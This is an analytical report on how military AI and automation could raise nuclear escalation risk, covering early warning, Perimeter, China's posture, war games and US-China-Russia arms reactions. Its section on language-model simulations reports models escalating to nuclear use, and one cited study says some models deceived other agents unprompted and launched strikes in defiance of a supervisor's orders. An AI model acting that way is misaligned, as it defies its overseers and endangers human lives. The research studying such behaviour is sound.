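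According to SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), large and varied nuclear forces will probably remain fairly secure in the near term, but smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, are more vulnerable.

### Conventional strikes on nuclear-related targets

A country can damage its enemy's nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons, and sometimes without meaning to. Many systems serve both conventional and nuclear war. SIPRI cites American early-warning satellites, which detect both conventional and nuclear missiles, and Russia's Iskander launchers, which can fire either kind. If an enemy attacked such a satellite or launcher to win a conventional battle, the country that owned it might conclude that a nuclear strike was next.

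Ukraine has tested this danger more than any other country. In May 2024 its drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and another drone flew towards a similar radar near Orsk, more than 1,500 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukrainian officials said Russia was using such radars to monitor their aerial operations. On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spider's Web, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian airbases. They hit long-range bombers that had been firing cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities but could also carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and roughly ten of those destroyed. Ukraine's security service said software could guide the drones if they lost their signal.

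Russia's nuclear doctrine allows it to consider using nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks facilities it needs for a nuclear response. A revision in November 2024 put more emphasis on attacks from the air and, as SIPRI notes, explicitly included drones. The attacks on the radars and bombers arguably met the doctrine's condition, yet Russia responded with conventional weapons. This is evidence that leaders do not follow such doctrines mechanically.

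The threshold formula suggests why the danger was limited. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so damage to a radar could not have been the start of a Ukrainian nuclear attack. Russia also kept its submarines and land-based missiles, so losing some bombers hardly raised V. If the United States had damaged the same radars during a war with Russia, Moscow would have had to consider a much higher p and would have had less warning of the missiles it feared.

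India and Pakistan came closer to that situation in May 2025, because both have nuclear weapons. On the last of four days of fighting, Indian missiles hit Nur Khan airbase in Rawalpindi, a hub for military transport and refuelling aircraft. The base is close to the headquarters of the division that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Indian officials have denied attacking nuclear sites, and striking an airbase is consistent with a conventional purpose. But to Pakistan, the strike could have looked like the start of an attempt to cut off the arsenal's commanders.

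Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a BrahMos cruise missile flying towards the base carried a nuclear warhead. He had a political interest in stressing the danger, but the timing is plausible. A BrahMos flies at nearly three times the speed of sound, about a kilometre a second, so a radar that detected it 40 kilometres away would give about 40 seconds' warning. No sensor could have identified the warhead in flight. The two countries agreed a ceasefire the same day.

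### What a frightened government can do

A government that doubts its missiles would survive has several options, and not all of them make its posture more dangerous.

| Response | Effect on leaders' time to decide | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Cuts it to minutes | A false alarm can start a war |
| Pre-delegation to fire on warning | Removes it | A subordinate or a machine makes the judgement |
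| Pre-delegation to fire if the leaders are dead | Can lengthen it | The system may wrongly conclude that they are dead |
| More warheads | Lengthens it if enough would survive | The rival may build more too |
| Dispersing launchers and bombers | Lengthens it once they have left their bases | It can look like preparation for an attack |
| Hiding or hardening weapons | Lengthens it | It is slow and expensive |

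Responses that lengthen decision time do so by reducing V. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* argues for them, with the aim of building forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". Launch on warning instead leaves the missiles as vulnerable as before and relies on firing them before they are destroyed.

The dangerous responses to a rival's better weapons are often the quickest to adopt. A country that already has warning satellites and missiles in silos can adopt launch on warning by changing its orders and training its crews, while developing a new class of submarines takes decades. If AI improves a rival's weapons faster than a navy can build submarines, a government may adopt a hair-trigger posture as a stopgap and then find it hard to give up.

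Countries often choose to add warheads, which is why FPRI expected better tracking of mobile missiles to cause arms races. If 5% of a force would survive an attack, a country with 100 single-warhead missiles could expect to keep five, and one with 400 could expect to keep 20. Many more than 20 would survive if the attacker could not expand its strike to match the larger force. Adding warheads to existing silo-based missiles helps much less, because the attacker then destroys several warheads with each silo.

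Dispersal is the hardest measure to time. Truck-mounted launchers are far safer once they have left their garrisons, so their government can wait. But leaving takes time, and the rival's satellites may see it happen. Even if the order was meant to make waiting safer, the rival could conclude that an attack was coming and that it had only a few hours in which the launchers were still easy to hit. Routine peacetime patrols avoid sending that signal, but they cost more and expose the weapons to accidents and theft.

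### Perimeter

The best-known case of pre-delegation is Perimeter, a Soviet system known in the West as "Dead Hand". The Soviets built it because they feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill everyone who could order retaliation. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone switched the system on, sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership and, if it could not, passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

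Former Soviet officers have also described rockets that would fly over the country after the officer's decision and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. By their account, the Soviet Union tested such a rocket in 1984 and put the system on duty the following year. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said in a newspaper interview that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty.

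Much else is in dispute. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that former officers said the system was meant to be activated in a crisis, while other former officials said the Soviet Union had studied and perhaps developed a dead hand but never deployed it. Some of these accounts may refer to different things. The leadership seems to have considered and rejected a fully automatic version, in which no officer would have had a say. Nobody outside Russia knows how much of the present system is automatic, what sensors it uses, or whether it is normally switched on.

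If the account that puts an officer in the bunker is right, Perimeter may have made a launch on a false alarm less likely. Soviet leaders who trusted the system did not have to launch before an attack killed them, which lowered V. In the earlier example, a fall in V from 25 to 1 would raise the launch threshold from 80% to 99%. Perimeter also waited for explosions, and sunlight is much less likely to be mistaken for an explosion than for a missile launch.

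But the system created a risk of its own. If a single nuclear explosion, perhaps an accident or an attack by a third country, had coincided with a communications failure, an officer in the bunker with less information than anyone in Moscow would have had to decide whether to launch. Modern AI could check more evidence before passing launch authority to the officer. It could also make it easier to remove the officer, who was the only person left to doubt that evidence.

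### China's early-warning counterstrike

China used to guard against a first strike by hiding a small number of missiles and accepting that it would retaliate late. The Pentagon believes China is now preparing to launch a counterstrike on early warning of an attack, which would be much faster. The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe exercises since 2017 in which the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, practised responding to such a warning.

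The forces China is building would suit this option. Analysts using satellite images have counted about 320 new silos for solid-fuelled missiles, which can launch quickly because crews do not have to fuel them first. The Pentagon's 2025 report estimated that China had put missiles in more than 100 of these silos. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) states that China is on course to expand from about 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035.

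China may want the silos partly so that more of its force survives an attack, so they do not prove that it intends to launch on warning. An attacker that needed two warheads for each silo would have to use 640 to destroy them all, nearly half of the roughly 1,370 American warheads on ballistic missiles. If the attacker could not tell empty silos from full ones, it would have to target both. The satellites and exercises are better evidence for launch on warning, since a country that planned only to absorb an attack would have less need to practise responding within minutes.

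China has confirmed some of the capabilities but not the policy. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) quotes a November 2025 government white paper that lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the abilities China is building. The white paper also repeats China's no-first-use pledge and states that the country keeps its forces at the minimum that national security requires.

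These statements need not contradict the American assessment. Beijing could argue that an enemy uses nuclear weapons when it launches them, so a counterstrike before they land would not be first use. But if China launched on a false alarm, it would be striking first and breaking its promise without realising it.

It is also unclear who would decide whether to launch in the time available. According to a report that Saalman cites, nuclear orders would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission, the party body that controls the armed forces, to the launch units, which would save time after the decision. But SIPRI notes that China may require a collective decision, and a committee would be hard to assemble in the few minutes between a confirmed warning and the first explosions. China would then have to let fewer people decide, agree its response in advance, or risk missing the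 chance to launch, and the American estimate of its warning speed does not show which it would choose.

### Are automated threats more believable?

So far the reasons for automating a launch have been defensive, but a government might also do it to intimidate. Leaders who threaten a war that would destroy their own country are hard to believe. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined a box with a roulette wheel inside. Each day the box had a small chance of starting an all-out war, and its owner could not stop it until the enemy gave in. He suggested that the more automatic the box was, the less reason the enemy would have to test the owner's nerve.

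Schwartz and Horowitz tested a version of this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. The first warning did not mention nuclear weapons, but Putin then threatened to fire at least one if NATO used them. In one version he kept the final decision to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft.

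In the first experiment, 800 members of the public each read one of the two nuclear threats. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They also rated a launch by mistake 13 points more likely, and 20% of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 11% of the other group.

This version stated outright that a computer would make the final decision, so the researchers removed that sentence and repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

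The third experiment involved 117 members of Parliament, who read both versions in random order. They put the chance of nuclear use at 39% for the automated threat and 38.5% for the other, a difference too small to be meaningful, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment could not separate these explanations. The average shift was only 0.18 on a seven-point scale, so most of the politicians may have moved little or not at all.

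The scenario also favoured the automated threat by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove that. It would not want to publish the code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it, and it could gain some of the same advantage by bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge these problems and call the effects "meaningful but modest". They argue that a target might still back down if it thought there was a reasonable chance the system was real.

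These results are therefore weak evidence that automation would win a crisis, though they show why a leader might be tempted to try it. Explicit nuclear threats of either kind also made the public more afraid of Russia and more willing to increase military spending than the vaguer warning did. A government that automated its threat could face a better-armed opponent a few years later. During the crisis itself, an opponent that believed the threat would have a new reason to attack the sensors and computers behind it.

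## What war games and simulations show about automated escalation

A government might automate its threats to frighten a rival. Two automated systems might also start a fight that neither government wanted. No known war has begun this way, so most of the evidence comes from war games, in which people act out a crisis, and from simulations in which AI models make the decisions.

### A clash between two patrol boats

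Suppose countries A and B both keep uncrewed patrol boats near a disputed reef and let software decide how to respond to a threat.

| Seconds | What happens | Why the rule seemed sensible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B's boat swerves towards A's to avoid a fishing vessel | Boats must avoid collisions |
| 5 | A's boat switches on the radar that aims its gun | A boat that waits may be too late to defend itself |
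| 15 | B's boat sends two drones towards A's | Such a radar often means that an attack is coming |
| 40 | A's boat shoots down the drones | Small drones may carry explosives |
| 60 | B's battery on shore fires a missile | A's boat has opened fire |
| 120 | The missile sinks A's boat | |

Ten minutes later, A's defence minister learns that B has sunk a boat, and B's minister learns that A has shot down two drones. Both reports are true, but neither mentions the fishing vessel.

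Speed alone would not have caused this escalation. Suppose each side takes five seconds to answer a hostile act and responds with one 1.5 times as severe. After a minute, the latest act is about 130 times as severe as the first. If each response is instead 0.8 times as severe as the act before it, the latest act after a minute is about 7% as severe as the first. As in Richardson's arms race, the strength of each reaction determines whether the exchange grows, but faster reactions leave people less time to step in before it does.

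### The flash crash

People who worry about a "flash war" often compare it with the stock market's flash crash. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The two federal market regulators reported that a mutual fund's program was selling a huge number of futures contracts, which are bets on the level of a share index, in an already nervous market. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Stock exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices.

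As at the reef, each program's output became another's input, and nobody had planned the result. The exchange could stop buyers and sellers together because every trade in the contracts went through its computers. But A and B can't undo the sinking of a ship, and they share no computer that could stop both navies. A side that paused alone might come under attack while it waited.

In other ways a battle is easier to contain than a market. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second, whereas a patrol boat that has fired its missiles must return to port for more. A warship 100 kilometres away, travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, would take two hours to arrive. The boat's software cannot give orders to a missile submarine, so people in another command would have to decide to join in. Leaders could use these delays to find out what had happened. Kill webs weaken this protection by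 connecting forces that would otherwise act separately.

A fast, unintended clash between forces that are already close together is therefore plausible. It could become a nuclear war just as fast only if governments had connected their nuclear forces to the same automated responses. It is more likely to lead to nuclear war because leaders mistake it for the start of a larger attack and decide to escalate.

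### Games with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes the best-known game on this subject. It was set in a future where China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance its power, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. Players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. The speed of those systems then led to unintended escalation.

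In RAND's interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. But people later died in the simulated conflict, and after the first deaths it was "a different game".

Real incidents support the idea that leaders care less about losing machines. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) recalls that Russian pilots forced an American drone to crash into the Black Sea in 2023. The United States did not retaliate with force. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off an airstrike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate. Uncrewed weapons may therefore let a government lose a skirmish without feeling it has to avenge anyone. The RAND game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones,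 perhaps for the same reason.

Wong and colleagues call their report exploratory. A game like theirs can reveal a sequence of events that planners had not thought of, which Wong considers the main value of gaming, but it cannot show how likely that sequence is. They ran only one game and had no version without autonomous systems for comparison, so the escalation might have happened anyway. People, rather than real weapons software, decided how the imaginary machines behaved.

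A later study, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, did include a comparison. It describes two exercises from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised a fictional nuclear power whose rival was threatening its ally. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group knew how far the rival had adopted AI. In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24.

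The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. More than 60% of the players in each group combined different kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, and nobody relied on military moves alone. In discussion, the players who were unsure about the rival's AI favoured more diplomatic contact to reduce that uncertainty. CSIS presents the results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

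These results are weak evidence, because a study this small could miss a large effect. If 60% of one group had combined different kinds of response, the study would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if about 97% of the other group had done the same. The exercises also tested only what people do when they read about a rival's AI. The organisers scripted the rival's moves, so no automated system reacted to anything.

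Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has helped design several games about automation. Breaking Defense describes one she developed with Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at a Washington think tank. It simulated a crisis in the South China Sea six years in the future, when both the United States and China would have large fleets of drones and uncrewed vessels. The experts who played it concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for these vehicles even if China refused.

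In another Hoover game, in autumn 2025, political staff and China specialists played senior Chinese generals. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, by a reporter who took part, describes a script in which the United States and China were close to war over Taiwan. The reporter writes that the game illustrated how an AI-enabled defensive system could make a crisis escalate out of control. Such games are better evidence of how people would respond to such a crisis than of how likely one is, because the organisers write the machines into the script.

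### Experts and language models in the same crisis

Schneider also worked on the most detailed comparison of people and AI models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three of OpenAI's language models, which simulated teams of experts. In the scenario, small Chinese militia boats have gathered near an American aircraft carrier in the Taiwan Strait. Each team first recommends rules for opening fire, including rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. It then learns that the weapon has misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews, and must plan a response.

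The players could take 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 roughly matched how often the experts took each action on 16 of them, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon, but only to find targets. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the weapon operate fully automatically.

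The models also imitated people poorly in other ways. Their simulated team members hardly ever disagreed, and describing the members as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their decisions. When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. This may be because protecting American lives ranked higher on the list. The human teams had a weakness too. Whether they were told that the AI weapon was accurate or inaccurate had no detectable effect on their recommendations.

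The language models in this study escalated in some ways and held back in others, but other researchers have cited the study as proof that such models are more aggressive than experts. All three models came from one company and are now several generations old.

### Language models as heads of state

Other studies have no human players. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight fictional countries, all controlled by the same language model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Every day, each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models this way, and started some simulations with an invasion or a cyberattack and others with no conflict.

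All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly and even without an initial conflict. They tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases one launched nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. Schneider, who also co-wrote this study, told Politico that it was "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation", as quoted by Futurism. OODA Loop's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* summarises the same Politico article and lists the same five models, so the Politico article is probably about this study and should not count as separate evidence.

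Newer models have produced similar results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 12 models. Some deceived others without being told to or launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders. Models with better reasoning were no safer.

The most widely discussed successor is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly picked one of 30 moves, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Each nuclear move had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and the other side would not know that this was unintended.

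Payne reports that 95% of the games reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher. The share with an actual nuclear strike may have been somewhat lower, because some moves above that level only threaten a strike, and on three occasions a model threatened a strategic attack before either side had used a nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents made less extreme moves more severe. No model chose any of the eight moves that involved a concession. When one side made a nuclear move, the other backed down only about a quarter of the time.

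GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when games had a deadline, meaning a known final turn. Without one, it typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against the other two models. With one, it typically went as far as threatening the enemy's cities, and it won six of eight games. Claude won all its open-ended games against the other models but only two of six with a deadline.

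The deadline may not have caused all of this, because the scenarios with deadlines also described higher stakes. In one, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, and in another it planned to overthrow the government. But GPT-5.2 also reached the nuclear level in a contest over mineral deposits, where its country's survival was not at risk.

Game theory predicts something similar even for calm players. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. When they knew which round would be the last, every game ended in an attack. In the final round, a player has no future peace to protect, so its rival has reason to attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each round before that.

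Escalation has stayed limited in some simulations. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put two AI-run nuclear powers with an old border dispute into a crisis, and expected escalation because of Rivera's and Payne's findings. Both sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, so League and Dawson raised the stakes by giving one side tactical nuclear weapons. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

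### One model, three answers

Payne's scoring helps to explain why the models escalated so much. On each turn, territory shifted towards whichever side had escalated more, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that made a concession would usually lose ground. Civilian deaths did not count in the score. The instructions could also push the models towards nuclear use, as in the scenario about an imminent attack, where they included the statement that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Payne's results are good evidence that these models would use nuclear weapons when the rules reward it, but much weaker evidence of what they would do in a real crisis.

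Two studies from August 2026 tested the same version of GPT-5.2 and got very different results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend one of five options in crises written by experts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory, and the instructions did not mention civilians or morality.

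| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Reached the level of tactical use in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country for up to 20 turns | Reached that level in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, in English | Make the last move against a defenceless opponent | Launched in every run |

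These figures are not directly comparable, because a game contains many decisions. If a model had a 2% chance of choosing a nuclear strike on each of 20 turns, it would have a 33% chance of choosing one at least once. Even allowing for this, the figures differ too much to support any single estimate of how dangerous GPT-5.2 is.

Other models launched less often in Touchent's test. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English when the two sides were level or when it was already winning, but it did in 90% of runs when it would otherwise lose. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English but only 17% in Japanese. Touchent suggests this may be because Japanese writing links nuclear weapons more closely with human suffering. Switching to Japanese did not have the same effect on models that launched almost every time in English.

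### From playing a leader to advising one

Language models would more realistically be used to summarise a crisis or draft options for people who then decide. Hardly anyone proposes to let a model act as president. Human decision-makers can reject bad advice, though automation bias makes them less likely to do so. Jensen and colleagues came closest to testing this advisory use, because their models recommended actions instead of carrying them out.

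Each of the eight models recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that suggests such threats so readily could make them seem normal. Limiting the models to a fixed list of options may have distorted the results slightly, since real advisers can propose something else. In a small test with a "none of the above" option, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

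The advice was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could therefore repeat the question until they got it, though seeing the answers disagree might instead make an official more cautious.

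The models' recommendations also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies. But analysts who used such a model to predict a rival's actions might overestimate how many nuclear threats some governments would make.

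Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, and Payne's simulation had no human players, so neither study can show whether the models were more reckless than people would have been. A 2021 study by Emery, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, gives some reason to think they were. It found that when the American military replaced human players with computer models in early war games, play became more "rational" but nuclear use increased. Human players are also an imperfect guide to how real leaders would act, because they know that nobody will die in a game.

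None of these studies tests what happened at the reef. Language models that make one decision per turn are very different from the software that steers a patrol boat and aims its gun. A closer test would run A's and B's control software against each other thousands of times in a simulator. But neither navy would give its software to the other, so each can only test its own against a guess at its rival's.

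## Are the United States, China and Russia reacting to one another?

Governments leave evidence of how they react to one another in their budgets, launch dates, speeches and weapons, though a navy cannot run its software against a rival's. The Cold War argument over multiple warheads produced four tests of whether a weapons programme is a reaction to a rival: when the programme began, what reasons officials gave, whether its design fits the rival's system, and whether it would have existed without the rival. Today's programmes pass only some of these tests.

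### Golden Dome and a Chinese satellite

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to design the national missile shield now called Golden Dome. The order called for a defence against every kind of missile attack "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which includes attacks by Russia and China. The programme's first goal is now much narrower. General Guetlein, who runs it, said in September 2026 that the priority was "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland", meaning a surprise strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a small hostile state.

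The Pentagon plans to build the shield in two stages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). By 2028 it would link existing sensors and interceptors to defend against these smaller attacks. By 2035 it would add newer technology, including directed-energy weapons such as lasers.

Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20. That averages $18.5 billion a year against $60 billion. Much of the gap may arise because the two estimates are for different shields, since the CBO priced one that would carry out the whole order. Guetlein has repeatedly said that outside estimates are based on a misunderstanding of his design, but the Pentagon has kept most of it secret and, according to a senior CBO official, refused the office's requests for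 briefings.

Chinese and Russian planners have even less to go on. If they believe Guetlein, they should expect a thin shield that their large arsenals could overwhelm, but the order describes one meant to stop those arsenals. A cautious planner would start preparing for the thicker shield now, as American planners did in response to Moscow's interceptors in the 1960s, even if Congress never pays for it.

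Interceptors in orbit would probably worry those planners most. The Space Force is developing them through a prize contest with four milestones. Twelve companies have passed the first, which involved moving data from sensors to interceptors and demonstrating propulsion on the ground, though the requirements varied by company. For the second, a company must launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space, in tests that begin in 2027. Each successful team will receive $126 million, and the first to succeed will get another $40 million. If all 12 succeeded, the Space Force would pay about $1.55 billion, nearly half of the $3.2 billion in prizes it has planned. Contracts to build a full set of interceptors would come later, if Guetlein's office decides the idea is feasible.

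China may have been the first to fire at a missile from a satellite. In early December 2026 Reuters reported that in late October a Chinese satellite called Shiyan-33 had fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), relies on three anonymous people familiar with the test. Reuters could not determine whether the projectile hit, where the missile came from or where it ended up.

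Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, confirmed on 5 December that China had used a weapon from space. His version differs in that he said China had tried to mask the test with a launch from the ground, as Altman (2026) reports in *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test*. His statement leaves it unclear whether the ground-launched missile was a target or only a distraction.

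There is little evidence from outside governments. Trevithick (2026) writes in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* that Shiyan-33's tracked path lines up with a reported missile test from the Taiyuan launch centre on 31 October, but that nobody has confirmed a connection. Commercial images taken before and after the test show steerable thrusters and no obvious launcher, although a weapon fired in a vacuum need not look like a missile. LeoLabs, a company that tracks satellites by radar, found "minor indications" of odd behaviour on 2 September and 27 October. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the company told Axios this was not enough to establish a clear link to the test.

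### Could the satellite be a reply?

China launched the armed satellite Shiyan-33 on 27 March 2026, 14 months after Trump's order, and fired its weapon 21 months after the order. The target date for the first orbital test of the American programme that began with the same order is 2028, about three years after it. Chinese engineers may work faster, but it is much more likely that they began before January 2025. They could still have been reacting to earlier American plans, since the Pentagon had announced in 2019 that it would study interceptors in orbit.

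Some analysts have suggested that the Chinese test had a more recent cause, the United States' public statement in September 2026 that it had weapons in orbit. The test followed within weeks. But Shiyan-33 and whatever it carried were already in space before the statement, which could therefore have affected only the date of the test or how openly China carried it out. Paparo's claim that China tried to disguise the launch is evidence against the test being a public reply.

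A journalist put this theory to China's Defence Ministry on 8 December. The spokesman, Jiang Bin, neither confirmed nor denied the test, according to Global Times' *China urges countries to oppose weaponization of outer space* (2026). He objected to "baseless hype" about a Chinese threat and said that China opposed an arms race in space. China cannot give a reason for building a weapon it does not acknowledge, so the test of stated reasons gives no result here.

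The weapon's design is consistent with China either copying Golden Dome or trying to counter it. If the weapon is meant to shoot down missiles, China would be copying the American idea, since this would do nothing to help Chinese missiles get through. But two of Reuters' sources said that American officials also see the weapon as a threat to their satellites, and it could be very effective against Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors. Those interceptors would circle the Earth, so only a few would be close enough to any launch site at a given moment. If the United States had 2,000 of them and one in 100 was within reach of China's silos, China would have to destroy only 20 to open a gap, provided that it launched its missiles before others moved into place.

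China would probably have pursued the Shiyan-33 programme without Golden Dome, though Golden Dome may have given it a reason to hurry. China destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile in 2007, and the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said in December that Chinese tests of space weapons had been going on for decades. Meink was defending America's own weapons in orbit, so he had reason to stress this history, but Paparo also said that the capability had not surprised him.

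Other sources give better evidence of China's concern about American missile defence. Saalman notes that China's arms-control white paper of November 2025 lists "missile penetration" among the abilities it is building. The glider that China tested in 2021 could approach the United States from a direction where American defences are weak. That test came more than three years before Golden Dome, so China seems to be reacting to American missile defence in general, over decades, and not specifically to Trump's order.

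The American response to Shiyan-33 has been quicker and more public. Paparo called the test "a challenge we must answer". Trump replied to the first reports by saying, "We test weapons in space. We're leading in space right now." A Chinese military expert quoted in Global Times' *Hype of alleged Chinese space weapon test* (2026) argued that Washington portrays China as a threat to justify its own space weapons. The test cannot have caused Golden Dome, which was already 21 months old, but it gives the programme's supporters a new argument when they are short of money.

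### Russia and the end of the ABM Treaty

Russia has had much longer to respond. The United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and did so in June 2002, saying it needed defences against states such as North Korea. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026), President Putin had already warned in 2001 that Russia would respond by developing nuclear weapons that do not follow a ballistic path. A ballistic warhead coasts along a predictable arc, so an interceptor can meet it. Russia has since developed three weapons that avoid that arc in different ways.

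| Weapon | How it could avoid missile defences | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Avangard, a hypersonic glider | Turns in flight, so defenders cannot predict its path | In service since 2019 |
| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | Flies low, with enough range to go round radars | Putin announced successful tests in 2023 and 2025 |
| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone | Approaches the coast underwater | Putin announced a successful test in 2025 |

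Burevestnik has the most troubled history. Putin unveiled it in March 2018, and within months news reports questioned whether its tests had succeeded, according to the podcast notes for Arms Control Wonk's *Putin's wonder weapons*. In August 2019 an engine exploded at a naval test range at Nyonoksa, in northern Russia. Beaudemont's *Poseidon, Burevestnik, Sarmat*, an article for a Ukrainian outlet, reports that five nuclear engineers and two soldiers died. Other reports link the accident to Burevestnik. Many Western experts were still sceptical when Putin announced a successful test four years later, according to the Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023).

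In October 2025 Russia claimed that its Burevestnik cruise missile had flown 14,000 kilometres. According to the website *Nuclear Arsenal of Russia*, nobody has independently verified this. In August 2026 two Russian aircraft that track missile flights arrived at an Arctic airfield. Analysts quoted in The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its "flying Chornobyl" Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) took this as a sign of preparations for another test, which may since have taken place.

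For a quarter of a century, Moscow has described these weapons as a response to American missile defence. When Putin presented them in 2018, he blamed the American withdrawal from the treaty. On 22 September 2025, speaking about Golden Dome, he said that interceptors in space "could nullify our efforts to maintain the status quo" in strategic weapons. CSIS's *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* points out that the October test came only weeks later, and that Putin stressed the missile's ability to evade defences when he announced the test. As with Shiyan-33, a few weeks were enough to schedule or publicise a test, but not to develop the missile.

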